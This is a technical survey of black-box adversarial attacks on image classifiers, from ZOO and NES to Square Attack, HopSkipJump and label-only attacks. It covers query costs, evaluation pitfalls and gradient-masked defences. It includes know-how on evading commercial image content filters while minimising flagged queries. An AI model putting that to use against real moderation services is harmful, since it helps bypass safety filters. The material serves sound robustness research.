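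Ilyas and colleagues used NES to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random target classes, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and up to a million queries per image. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of the images and took 4,910 queries on average. ZOO's basic method would need 6,144 queries to estimate one full gradient, so NES usually finishes before that method could take one step on the whole image.

Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation. Its 4,910 queries are about a hundred times fewer than ZOO's 510,000. But ZOO keeps reducing the $L_2$ distortion after succeeding, while NES stops at the first success within its limit. When Tu and colleagues counted ZOO's queries only up to the first success, in their smaller search space and on the same type of network, the mean was 10,015. Much of the hundredfold difference therefore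 probably comes from when the attacks stop. An $L_\infty$ change of 0.05 to every colour value also has an $L_2$ distortion of up to 2.8, about seven times ZOO's targeted mean in 2017. In the revised paper, Ilyas and colleagues decline to compare the two attacks directly because $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distortions are incompatible and because of the "fixed-budget nature" of ZOO's optimisation, presumably meaning its set number of iterations.

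The revision also drops CIFAR-10 and reports medians. On ImageNet, the first version reports a mean of 24,780 queries and the second a median of 11,550, both with a success rate of 99.2%. If both figures come from the same kind of run, a minority of hard images raises the mean to more than twice the median.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispense with gradients altogether. Their attack uses random search, which tries a random change and keeps it if the loss falls. The loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so a negative value means success. For an $L_\infty$ limit $\varepsilon$, the attack works as follows:

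1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering each colour by $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour, set the change inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
3. Send the new image to the target model, and keep the square only if the loss falls.
4. Repeat with progressively smaller squares until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

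On the four-pixel image with $\varepsilon = 0.06$, suppose the random start raises the first and third pixels and lowers the other two. The changes cancel, and A still leads by 0.4. If the next "square" is the first pixel and the attack switches it from raised to lowered, the lead drops by 0.48 to −0.08. This changes the label to B without the attack having to compute a slope.

The squares start at a set fraction of the image's area, and the attack halves that fraction eight times over 10,000 iterations. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly started at 30%. Starting from 30%, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image are 18 pixels wide at first, 12 after ten iterations, 9 after 50, and 1 by the end.

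Square-shaped changes work well against convolutional networks because the first layer scans the image with small square filters. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more filter positions than any other shape. Tests on an ImageNet network support this. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took a mean of 401 queries. Arranging the same number of pixels in a square reduced the mean to 153, and giving each colour in the square a single sign reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the mean from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

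The paper's convergence proof covers the version with independent signs, which needs 153 queries, but not the faster version. A square of uniform colour can't be used to detect a gradient that alternates like a checkerboard, because the contributions cancel. Real gradients are apparently smooth enough that this doesn't matter much.

The original paper reports query counts for undefended networks only on ImageNet, but *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) gives them for CIFAR-10. It compares three untargeted attacks on all 9,498 test images that a ResNet-18 network classified correctly, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. SimBA, an earlier random search that adds small, mutually orthogonal changes one at a time, succeeded on 99.81% of the images with a mean of 233 queries. Square Attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 147 queries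 and a median of 67. The paper's own attack, RIBA, also succeeded on every image, with a mean of 107 and a median of 50.

These counts aren't directly comparable with NES's 4,910, which is for targeted attacks, where the image must be classified as a chosen class. On one ImageNet network, Square Attack needed a mean of 197 queries for untargeted attacks and 4,584 for targeted ones, about 23 times as many. The ratio should be smaller with only ten classes, and for AutoZOOM with the resizer it was about 6 on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10.

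### The same counts in seconds and dollars

The table converts the mean query counts to time, again at 0.1 seconds per query, and to cost at Clarifai's old price, without the free allowance. The goals and distortion limits differ between rows, so the table shows the scale of the effort but doesn't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Goal | Queries per image | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 settings, CIFAR-10 | Small distortion | 510,000 | 14 hours | $1,224 |
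| ZOO at $\lambda = 10$, MNIST | Targeted, first success | 13,325 | 22 minutes | $32 |
| ZOO at $\lambda = 10$, CIFAR-10 | Targeted, first success | 10,015 | 17 minutes | $24 |
| NES, CIFAR-10 | Targeted, within a limit | 4,910 | 8 minutes | $12 |
| AutoZOOM with resizer, CIFAR-10 | Targeted, first success | 624 | 62 seconds | $1.50 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder, MNIST | Targeted, first success | 510 | 51 seconds | $1.22 |
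| AutoZOOM with autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | Targeted, first success | 259 | 26 seconds | $0.62 |
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, within a limit | 147 | 15 seconds | $0.35 |

The price alone would deter most attackers at ZOO's 2017 settings. When an attack needs only a few hundred queries, neither price nor delay is much of an obstacle, so a service would have to detect the attack itself, for example by checking for many near-identical images sent in quick succession.

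### When the better attack has the higher mean

Averaging the query count over successes only, as most papers do, can even reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A fools 90 of 100 images with 500 queries each and fails on the other ten. Attack B fools the same 90 with 400 queries each and the other ten with 9,000 each. B's mean is

$$\frac{90 \times 400 + 10 \times 9{,}000}{100} = 1{,}260,$$

while A's is 500. B is better on every single image, but its mean is two and a half times as high because it includes the hard images.

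Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into the same problem in an $L_2$ comparison on ImageNet. On one network, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA only 651, but Square Attack failed on 7.1% of the images and SimBA on 35.5%. When they recalculated using only the images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

AutoZOOM's tables contain a subtler case. On CIFAR-10, ZOO with the autoencoder took a mean of 5,793 queries to its first success at $\lambda = 1$, but only 5,773 to succeed and get below the distortion threshold. No single attack can meet the stricter condition sooner, so the second mean must be lower because it leaves out the 0.11% of successful attacks that never got below the threshold. If there were about 900 attacks, that is one attack, which must have taken at least 23,600 queries to succeed.

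One remedy is to count every failure as using the maximum number of queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries, A's mean becomes 1,450 and B's stays at 1,260, so B correctly ranks ahead of A again. Square Attack's mean in the $L_2$ comparison becomes about 1,730 and SimBA's about 3,970. But the result depends on the limit. With a limit of 9,000, A would average 1,350, and with a very high limit, the mean would depend almost entirely on the failure rate.

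Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids having to choose a single query limit. In the invented example, B's curve would reach 90% at 400 queries and A's at 500. After that, only B's would rise, at 9,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues plot such curves up to 200 and up to 10,000 queries. SimBA's curve levels off because the attack can't undo its earlier changes and stops improving once it reaches its distortion limit. A mean over successes wouldn't show this. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* also plots success at lower limits, and RIBA is ahead of Square Attack at all of them.

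The bias is largest on defended models, where most attacks fail. Square Attack's published mean of 299 queries on MNIST is for a defended network that still classified 87% of the images correctly after the attack, so the mean leaves out nearly all of the queries the attack made.

### Score-based attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that read confidence scores now routinely fool undefended CIFAR-10 networks. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while attacks that see only labels need thousands. RIBA's median of 50 queries is close to the 40 passes of a 20-step PGD attack, although PGD would often need fewer steps on an undefended network. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a general shift from estimating gradients to searching directly, as Square Attack does.

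It is less clear which kind of search is best. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, say that researchers have barely explored how the choice of optimisation method affects these attacks. One particle-swarm attack in their survey has a reported success rate of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and uses fewer queries than ZOO, though it is now very easy to use fewer queries than ZOO.

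Some newer attacks use extra queries to make the changes harder to see. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) changes one pixel at a time, in an order determined by a surrogate model's gradients. For each pixel, it tries all eight ways of raising or lowering the three colours by $\varepsilon$ and keeps the best one if it reduces the loss. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes $1{,}024 \times 8 = 8{,}192$ queries. With a limit of 4/255, it fooled an undefended network on all 1,000 images with a mean of 1,997 queries, enough to try about 250 pixels. A random order took 2,220, so the surrogate reduced the mean by only 10%.

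In the same test, another attack, MCG, which trains a network to generate perturbations, succeeded on 99.5% of the images with a mean of 745 queries. GreedyPixel took 1.8 seconds per image and MCG 3.7, because GreedyPixel sends its eight queries for each pixel in parallel. On a service that answers one query at a time in 0.1 seconds, GreedyPixel would take 200 seconds and MCG 75. If the service answered eight queries in parallel, GreedyPixel would take about 25 seconds. GreedyPixel's clearer advantage is that its changes are harder to see. In a study with 30 participants, 47 of 50 GreedyPixel images counted as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 8 of 50 for MCG.

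Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but their result tables don't include Square Attack. Their mean query counts appear to include failed attacks, each counted at the full query limit. For example, another attack, SQBA, has a success rate of 13% and a mean of 17,418 queries under a limit of 20,000. If each failure counted as 20,000 queries, the 87% of images on which SQBA failed would account for 17,400 of that mean.

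Other recent comparisons are harder to interpret. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, train an agent to add and remove noise in small patches. On CIFAR-10 they report a mean of 60 queries, against 81.6 to 841.4 for five other attacks. They limited their own attack to 3,500 queries and say that experiments with the other attacks allowed 10,000. They say they generated the other attacks' results with the best published parameters, but took most of the distortion limits from the original papers, so it isn't clear which query counts are new.

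Copying published figures is risky even when the limits match. Andriushchenko and colleagues took some rival attacks' results from the original papers, but they reran an attack called Bandits and found a bug in how its code selected images. After they fixed the bug, Bandits' failure rate on one ImageNet network was 2.0% instead of the published 8.4%.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sarkar and colleagues, the difference in limits probably matters little, because five of the six attacks succeeded on every image and the sixth on 99%. The definition of a query matters more. At every step, their attack measures how the correct class's score responds to noise in each patch of the image. With 2 by 2 pixel patches, a CIFAR-10 image has 256 patches and a 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 12,544. If each patch takes its own forward pass, one scan of an ImageNet image would exceed the limit of 3,500 queries,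 so the published counts almost certainly exclude the scans. If the 60 queries reported on CIFAR-10 are really 60 steps with a full scan each, the attack sends more than 15,000 images to the target model, more than ZOO needed for a first success.

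## Attacks that see only the label, and what a query costs, 2017–2026

Labels carry information only near the boundary between classes. The four-pixel classifier, for example, returns label A for every change with an $L_2$ distortion below 0.05. Label-only attacks therefore find the boundary first, then search for the point on it closest to the original image. By 2019 they could get close to white-box distortions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 to 20,000 queries per image. Since 2023, researchers have also questioned whether every query should count equally.

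### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reversed the usual order of an attack. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and then reduces the distortion:

1. Draw random noise until the model assigns it to a wrong class. For a targeted attack, take any image that the model assigns to the target class.
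2. Move a short distance in a random direction, staying equally far from the original image.
3. Move slightly towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it. Otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original become vanishingly small.

The attack adjusts the length of its sideways steps as it runs. Where the boundary looks flat, about half of these steps should stay on the misclassified side, so a much lower share means the steps are too long. Ten runs on one image ended at two different places on the boundary, at similar distances from the original.

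Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's networks and 1,000 random images from each dataset. They report the median squared $L_2$ distance divided by the number of coordinates, so a score $s$ corresponds to an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{784s}$ on MNIST and $\sqrt{3072s}$ on CIFAR-10. The table gives the converted medians.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
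|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | – | 0.28 | – |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | – | 0.13 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.31 | 1.94 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 2.26 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's distortion was 28% above the Carlini-Wagner attack's in the untargeted test and 16% above it in the targeted one. On CIFAR-10 the two were close, and the untargeted Boundary Attack had slightly lower distortion. That result means only that the Carlini-Wagner attack, at its default settings, did not find the closest adversarial examples, since an attacker with the weights could also run the Boundary Attack. DeepFool's median of 0.13 is far below the mean of 0.85 that Carlini and Wagner reported for it on the same network design. A few hard images can raise the mean above the median, but a sixfold gap suggests that the two implementations differed.

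On an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries (forward passes) per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. At a tenth of a second per query, the Boundary Attack would take 33 hours per image. The Boundary Attack paper gives no such count for MNIST or CIFAR-10, and it notes that the changes to the image become barely visible long before the attack converges.

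### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step: it goes back and tries another. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected images as well, because each one shows which side of the boundary a direction leads to. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three operations:

1. **Bisection.** Test the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original, keep the half that contains the boundary, and continue until the image lies almost on it.
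2. **Gradient direction.** Add small random changes to the boundary image and use the labels to estimate which way leads deeper into the wrong class.
3. **Step.** Move in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result.

If $u_1, \dots, u_B$ are random directions of length 1, the estimate in the second operation is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

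where $\phi$ is 1 if the model misclassifies the image and −1 if it doesn't. The attack also subtracts the average of $\phi$ from each term, which reduces the noise when the image isn't exactly on the boundary.

Suppose the attack on the four-pixel image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) starts from (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), which the model assigns to B. Bisection finds the boundary at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6), a distance of 0.1 from the original. With a perfect estimate of the direction, (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a step of 0.1 gives (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65), well inside B. Bisecting between this point and the original finds the boundary at a distance of 0.058 from the original, already close to the minimum of 0.05.

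Real estimates are much rougher. Suppose the boundary is flat and the image lies exactly on it. Once the label has corrected its sign, a random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average component of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ along the true gradient. The $B$ terms therefore add up to $B\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ in the right direction and about $\sqrt{B}$ in random ones. In the terms used earlier for random-direction estimates, even the best scaling leaves a squared error of about

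$$\frac{d}{d + 2B/\pi}.$$

HopSkipJump uses 100 labels in its first round, which gives an error of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Exact slopes along about 64 directions ($2B/\pi$, where $B$ is the number of labels) would give about the same error. NES, the score-based attack, needs two queries for each slope, so 100 queries would give it only 50. On a flat boundary, labels are therefore about as useful for this kind of estimate as scores are to NES.

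The number of random directions grows with the square root of the round number, while bisection in $L_2$ takes only about 15 queries on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10. An attacker can therefore complete about five rounds with 1,000 queries and a little over 40 with 20,000.

### Distortion at a given number of queries

A label-only attack of this kind starts from an image that is already misclassified, so its success rate is 100% from the start. If that image is pure noise, its $L_2$ distance from an MNIST digit is about 16, almost twice the median distance to the nearest digit with a different label. The attack's progress can therefore be measured only by the distortion after a stated number of queries.

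Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured this on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. They also ran Opt, an earlier attack that searches for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary. The table gives median $L_2$ distortions, and the CIFAR-10 target is a 20-layer ResNet.

| Attack | Queries | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
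|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1,000 | 6.14 | 5.41 | 2.78 | 7.83 |
| Boundary Attack | 5,000 | 5.45 | 5.38 | 2.34 | 5.91 |
| Boundary Attack | 20,000 | 1.50 | 1.98 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Opt | 1,000 | 6.79 | 4.84 | 2.07 | 8.21 |
| Opt | 5,000 | 3.76 | 3.90 | 0.77 | 4.76 |
| Opt | 20,000 | 2.07 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,000 | 2.46 | 3.26 | 0.56 | 2.53 |
| HopSkipJump | 5,000 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
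| HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 1.48 | 1.96 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

HopSkipJump has the lowest distortion throughout, but its lead depends heavily on the number of queries. On MNIST, its untargeted distortion is less than a third of the Boundary Attack's at 5,000 queries and almost the same at 20,000. Opt beats the Boundary Attack in all four columns at 5,000 queries but loses in all four at 20,000, so a paper that reported only one budget could have ranked either attack first.

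The paper also plots median distortion against queries, which solves this problem. The curve shows the median distortion after a given number of queries, and how many queries it takes for half the images to have an adversarial example within a given distortion limit. That query count is the same measure as a score-based attack's median query count if failures count as needing infinitely many queries, so the curve puts both families on the same scale. The median gives little information about the hardest images, so the paper adds the quartiles and plots the success rate at different distortion limits.

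HopSkipJump's median untargeted $L_\infty$ distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.023 after 1,000 queries, 0.008 after 5,000 and 0.005 after 20,000. On MNIST it was 0.235, 0.167 and 0.136 at the same query counts. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's distortion was within 8/255 for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images. The Boundary Attack reached that rate only after 20,000. Square Attack needed a median of 67 queries at the 8/255 limit on the CIFAR-10 network in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*.

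An ordinary image file stores only whole pixel levels, so it could not preserve the smallest of these distortions. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_2$ distortion of 0.13 changes each value by about 0.6 levels out of 255, and an $L_\infty$ distortion of 0.005 is 1.3 levels. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that many label-only attacks need non-trivial changes before they work on a service that accepts only whole pixel levels. Part of the improvement between 5,000 and 20,000 queries is therefore useful for measuring a model's robustness but not for attacking such a service.

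Researchers are still developing label-only attacks, including *GuidedRay* (2026), which is for targeted attacks, and the one in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). Label-only attacks still need far more queries than score-based ones.

### When labels do better than scores

Some older score-based attacks do worse than HopSkipJump, even though they use the model's output scores and HopSkipJump uses only its labels. HopSkipJump roughly matched ZOO's untargeted distortions after 20,000 queries on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, about 75 and 100 times fewer than the estimates for ZOO. The attacks were tested on different networks, and HopSkipJump's figures are medians while ZOO's are means, but neither difference is likely to explain so large a gap.

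NES, a closer match, took a mean of 4,910 queries for targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05. HopSkipJump's median targeted distortion fell from 0.134 at 1,000 queries to 0.028 at 5,000, so it passed 0.05 between those two query counts.

Suya and colleagues tested this kind of reversal directly. They adapted Square Attack for an attacker who sees only the predicted class and its score, the top-k setting with k = 1. In targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the previous best, a version of NES designed for this setting. But SignFlip, which sees only the label and keeps the image in the target class throughout, beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts. The set-up came from Ilyas and colleagues' revised paper, which used ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, so the gap may differ with ten classes.

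An attacker who sees scores can ignore them, so the best possible score-based attack is at least as good as the best possible label-only attack. A published score-based attack that loses to a label-only one makes poor use of the scores. A new top-score attack that beats only other top-score attacks may still be worse than a method that needs less access, so evaluations should compare it with the strongest attack that needs the same access or less, including label-only attacks. The same applies to white-box attacks, as the Boundary Attack's CIFAR-10 result shows.

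A comparison can also unfairly favor a new attack if that attack has a resource its rivals lack, such as a surrogate model. The rivals should get the same resource wherever they can use it. Suya and colleagues gave an older attack a surrogate and overturned a later paper's claim to have beaten it.

### Queries that cost more than others

All of these comparisons treat queries as equal. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for many of the systems that an attacker would actually want to fool. A content filter, for example, exists to catch prohibited images. If it classifies an image as acceptable, nothing further happens, but if it flags the image, the service may slow down or suspend the account. They propose counting the two kinds of query separately:

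$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. The extra cost depends only on the classifier's answer, so a harmless image that the filter flags by mistake costs as much as a prohibited one it flags correctly.

They measured both counts on an ImageNet network, treating the original class of each image as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median distortion of 10 in $L_2$ or 8/255 in $L_\infty$. Sign-OPT is a later version of Opt, and RayS is an $L_\infty$ attack that changes every pixel by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of signs.

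| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| $L_2$ | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| $L_2$ | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| $L_2$ | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| $L_\infty$ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| $L_\infty$ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries in every row are flagged, as one would expect of attacks that keep testing both sides of a boundary. Within each norm, the attack with fewer total queries also has fewer flagged ones, so the choice of weights can change the margins but not the ranking. HopSkipJump uses 2.6 times fewer queries than the Boundary Attack and 4 times fewer flagged ones. RayS's advantage over HopSkipJump is 11 times for total queries and 7 times for flagged ones.

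Rankings do change once researchers design attacks for the weighted cost. Debenedetti and colleagues built variants that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some need far more queries overall. Their variant of HopSkipJump cuts flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 on ImageNet but multiplies unflagged queries by about 1,400. Applying these factors to the table's figures saves about 340 flagged queries and adds about 1.13 million unflagged ones, so the variant has a lower weighted cost only if $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is more than about 3,300 times $c_0$. From the published rules of two social networks, they estimate a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, which they call an educated guess. The break-even point lies inside that range, so the estimate is too wide to determine which version has the lower weighted cost.

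Against a commercial image filter, the original RayS attack took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the variant took 311, 79 of them flagged. At the same distortion, the variant costs less once $c_{\text{flagged}}$ exceeds 0.92 times $c_0$.

### Results at different cost ratios

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the earlier variants in effect treat unflagged queries as free. Their framework adjusts an attack to whatever cost ratio the evaluator chooses. They set the cost of an ordinary query to 1 and that of a query classified as the original class to $c^\star$:

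$$\text{total cost} = c^\star \cdot N_{\text{original class}} + N_{\text{other classes}}.$$

This is the same formula in different units, with $c^\star = 1 + c_{\text{flagged}}/c_0$. A ratio of 1 gives the ordinary query count.

GeoDA, CGBA and SurFree are later label-only attacks that exploit the geometry of the decision boundary. The next table gives their median $L_2$ distortions on ImageNet, first for the standard attack and then for the adjusted one.

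| Ratio $c^\star$ | Cost limit | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | CGBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 → 2.13 | 2.80 → 2.93 | 1.21 → 1.15 | 4.09 → 3.45 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 → 2.39 | 3.21 → 2.80 | 1.42 → 1.33 | 5.19 → 3.52 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 → 2.16 | 4.02 → 2.11 | 2.22 → 1.58 | 5.21 → 3.80 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 → 12.28 | 10.80 → 5.78 | 9.97 → 6.23 | 17.49 → 7.59 |

At a ratio of 2, the adjustment makes little difference to most of the attacks and makes GeoDA slightly worse. At 1,000, it reduces the distortion by 38% to 57%. Standard HopSkipJump beats standard GeoDA at ratios of 2 and 5 but loses to it at 100 and 1,000. At 1,000, CGBA beats GeoDA in the standard versions but loses to it in the adjusted ones.

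The rows also differ in how many queries the attacks can make. If half of a standard attack's queries are expensive, the cost limits allow about 6,700, 5,000, 3,000 and 500 queries, from top to bottom. The standard attacks do badly at a ratio of 1,000 largely because they must stop so early, and HopSkipJump may fall behind GeoDA simply because it is weaker in short runs. When two attacks have the same share of expensive queries, a higher ratio has the same effect on both as a smaller query limit, which a curve of distortion against ordinary queries would already show.

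### Whether evaluators can agree on the weights

Weighted query costs depend on the service. The commercial filter in the RayS experiment charged the same for every query, so the ratio of flagged to unflagged query costs was 1, although the same images might lead to a suspension on another service. Penalties can also rise in steps. The platform rules that Debenedetti and colleagues cite restrict an account only after several violations, but their formula gives the first flagged image the same weight as the one that triggers the suspension. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weights have no natural meaning because neither dataset has a prohibited class.

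Debenedetti and colleagues accept that the costs are hard to estimate and vary between applications. They recommend reporting the total and flagged query counts so that readers can apply their own weights. This is easy on either dataset, since an evaluator only has to count how often the model returned the original label. But Salmani and colleagues note that each class could have its own cost, in which case two counts would not be enough.

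A service may also detect runs of very similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) tests such a detector on query sequences from several attacks, including the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, mixed with thousands of ordinary images. On average, the detector identified a sequence within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. If a service blocked the sender after 20 queries, the large difference between the query counts of HopSkipJump and Square Attack would hardly matter, because HopSkipJump would not get through its first 100 random directions and Square Attack, with its median of 67 queries, would usually fail too.

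## Defended models: when black-box attacks beat gradient attacks, 2018–2026

Almost any good attack fools an undefended network on nearly every image, so attacks on these networks differ only in distortion, queries and time. On networks trained to resist attack, success rates differ too. On some of these networks, an attack that uses only the model's output scores or labels succeeds more often than one that uses exact gradients. Researchers usually report these tests as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

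### Why white-box success should be the ceiling

An attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them and run Square Attack or HopSkipJump, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. But results tables compare particular algorithms, and the white-box entry is often PGD, which uses the weights only to compute the gradient of one loss. If that gradient is useless, PGD can do worse than a black-box attack.

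A model whose gradients don't help an attacker is said to have gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of a defence causes this, and they found three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop on each image.

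*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences it examined relied on masking gradients. Its gradient-based attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. If a defence uses a filter that has no useful gradient but barely changes the image, the attacker can apply the filter normally on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass. This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031, such attacks reduced the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences to between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training, which doesn't mask gradients in this way, kept 47% accuracy.

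### A loss with zero gradient

Suppose the owner of the four-pixel classifier multiplies both logits by 1,000. For the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) they become 4,400 and 4,000. Every image keeps its label, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class A is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_A - 1)\,\nabla_x z_A + p_B\,\nabla_x z_B.$$

The true value of $p_B$ is now about $e^{-400}$, or $10^{-174}$. Networks usually run in single precision, which can't represent a positive number much smaller than $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores $p_B$ as 0 and $p_A$ as 1, and both terms become zero. FGSM then multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the sign of zero, which leaves the image unchanged. PGD also leaves the image unchanged if it starts from the original image.

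The difference between the logits still has a usable gradient, and an attacker who follows it flips the label with the same change of 0.06 per pixel as before. The scaling doesn't affect a label-only attack. A score-based attack needs the logits, since the rounded confidence scores of 1 and 0 are as flat as the loss.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a defended CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every coordinate. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

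In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-tested defensive distillation on 100 MNIST images. Robust accuracy was 95% to 99% under attacks through the softmax, but 0% to 1% under attacks on the logits. The $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5 was enough to turn any image plain grey, so a robust accuracy of 95% should have looked impossible. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that distillation made little difference to the query efficiency of HopSkipJump, a black-box attack.

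A gradient attack can also fail because it stops too soon. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a CIFAR-10 defence that combines several networks. Its developers had evaluated it with 10 steps of PGD. In the re-test, its robust accuracy was 48% with 10 steps and 0% with 100.

### MNIST: Square Attack against PGD

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network is the best-known case of a good defence on which a black-box attack does better than PGD. Croce and Hein tested it and eight other defended MNIST models with 18 versions of PGD, covering every combination of three losses and three step sizes, with and without momentum. Each version had 100 steps and five starts, or 1,000 passes per image. At an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, the best version left Mądry's network with a robust accuracy of 90.3%, while a single run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries left it with 88.6%.

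Square Attack beat the best PGD version on eight of the nine models, by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points, and tied on the ninth, where both reached 0%. The budgets were unequal, since Square Attack used five times as many passes as any one PGD version. However, the PGD result for each model was the best of 18 versions, which together took 18,000 passes per image.

More queries helped only slightly. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack from 50 starts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million per image, and lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network to 88.25%. The best white-box attack at the time had lowered it slightly further, to 88.13%. On TRADES, another standard defended MNIST model, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 92.58%, beating the white-box record of 93.33%.

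The gap is far larger in $L_2$. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network, though trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, also kept quite good accuracy under PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it at lower limits:

| $L_2$ limit | PGD, one start | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
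| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

Square Attack made the network misclassify almost every image, using up to 10,000 queries and just over half the distortion the network had seemed to withstand.

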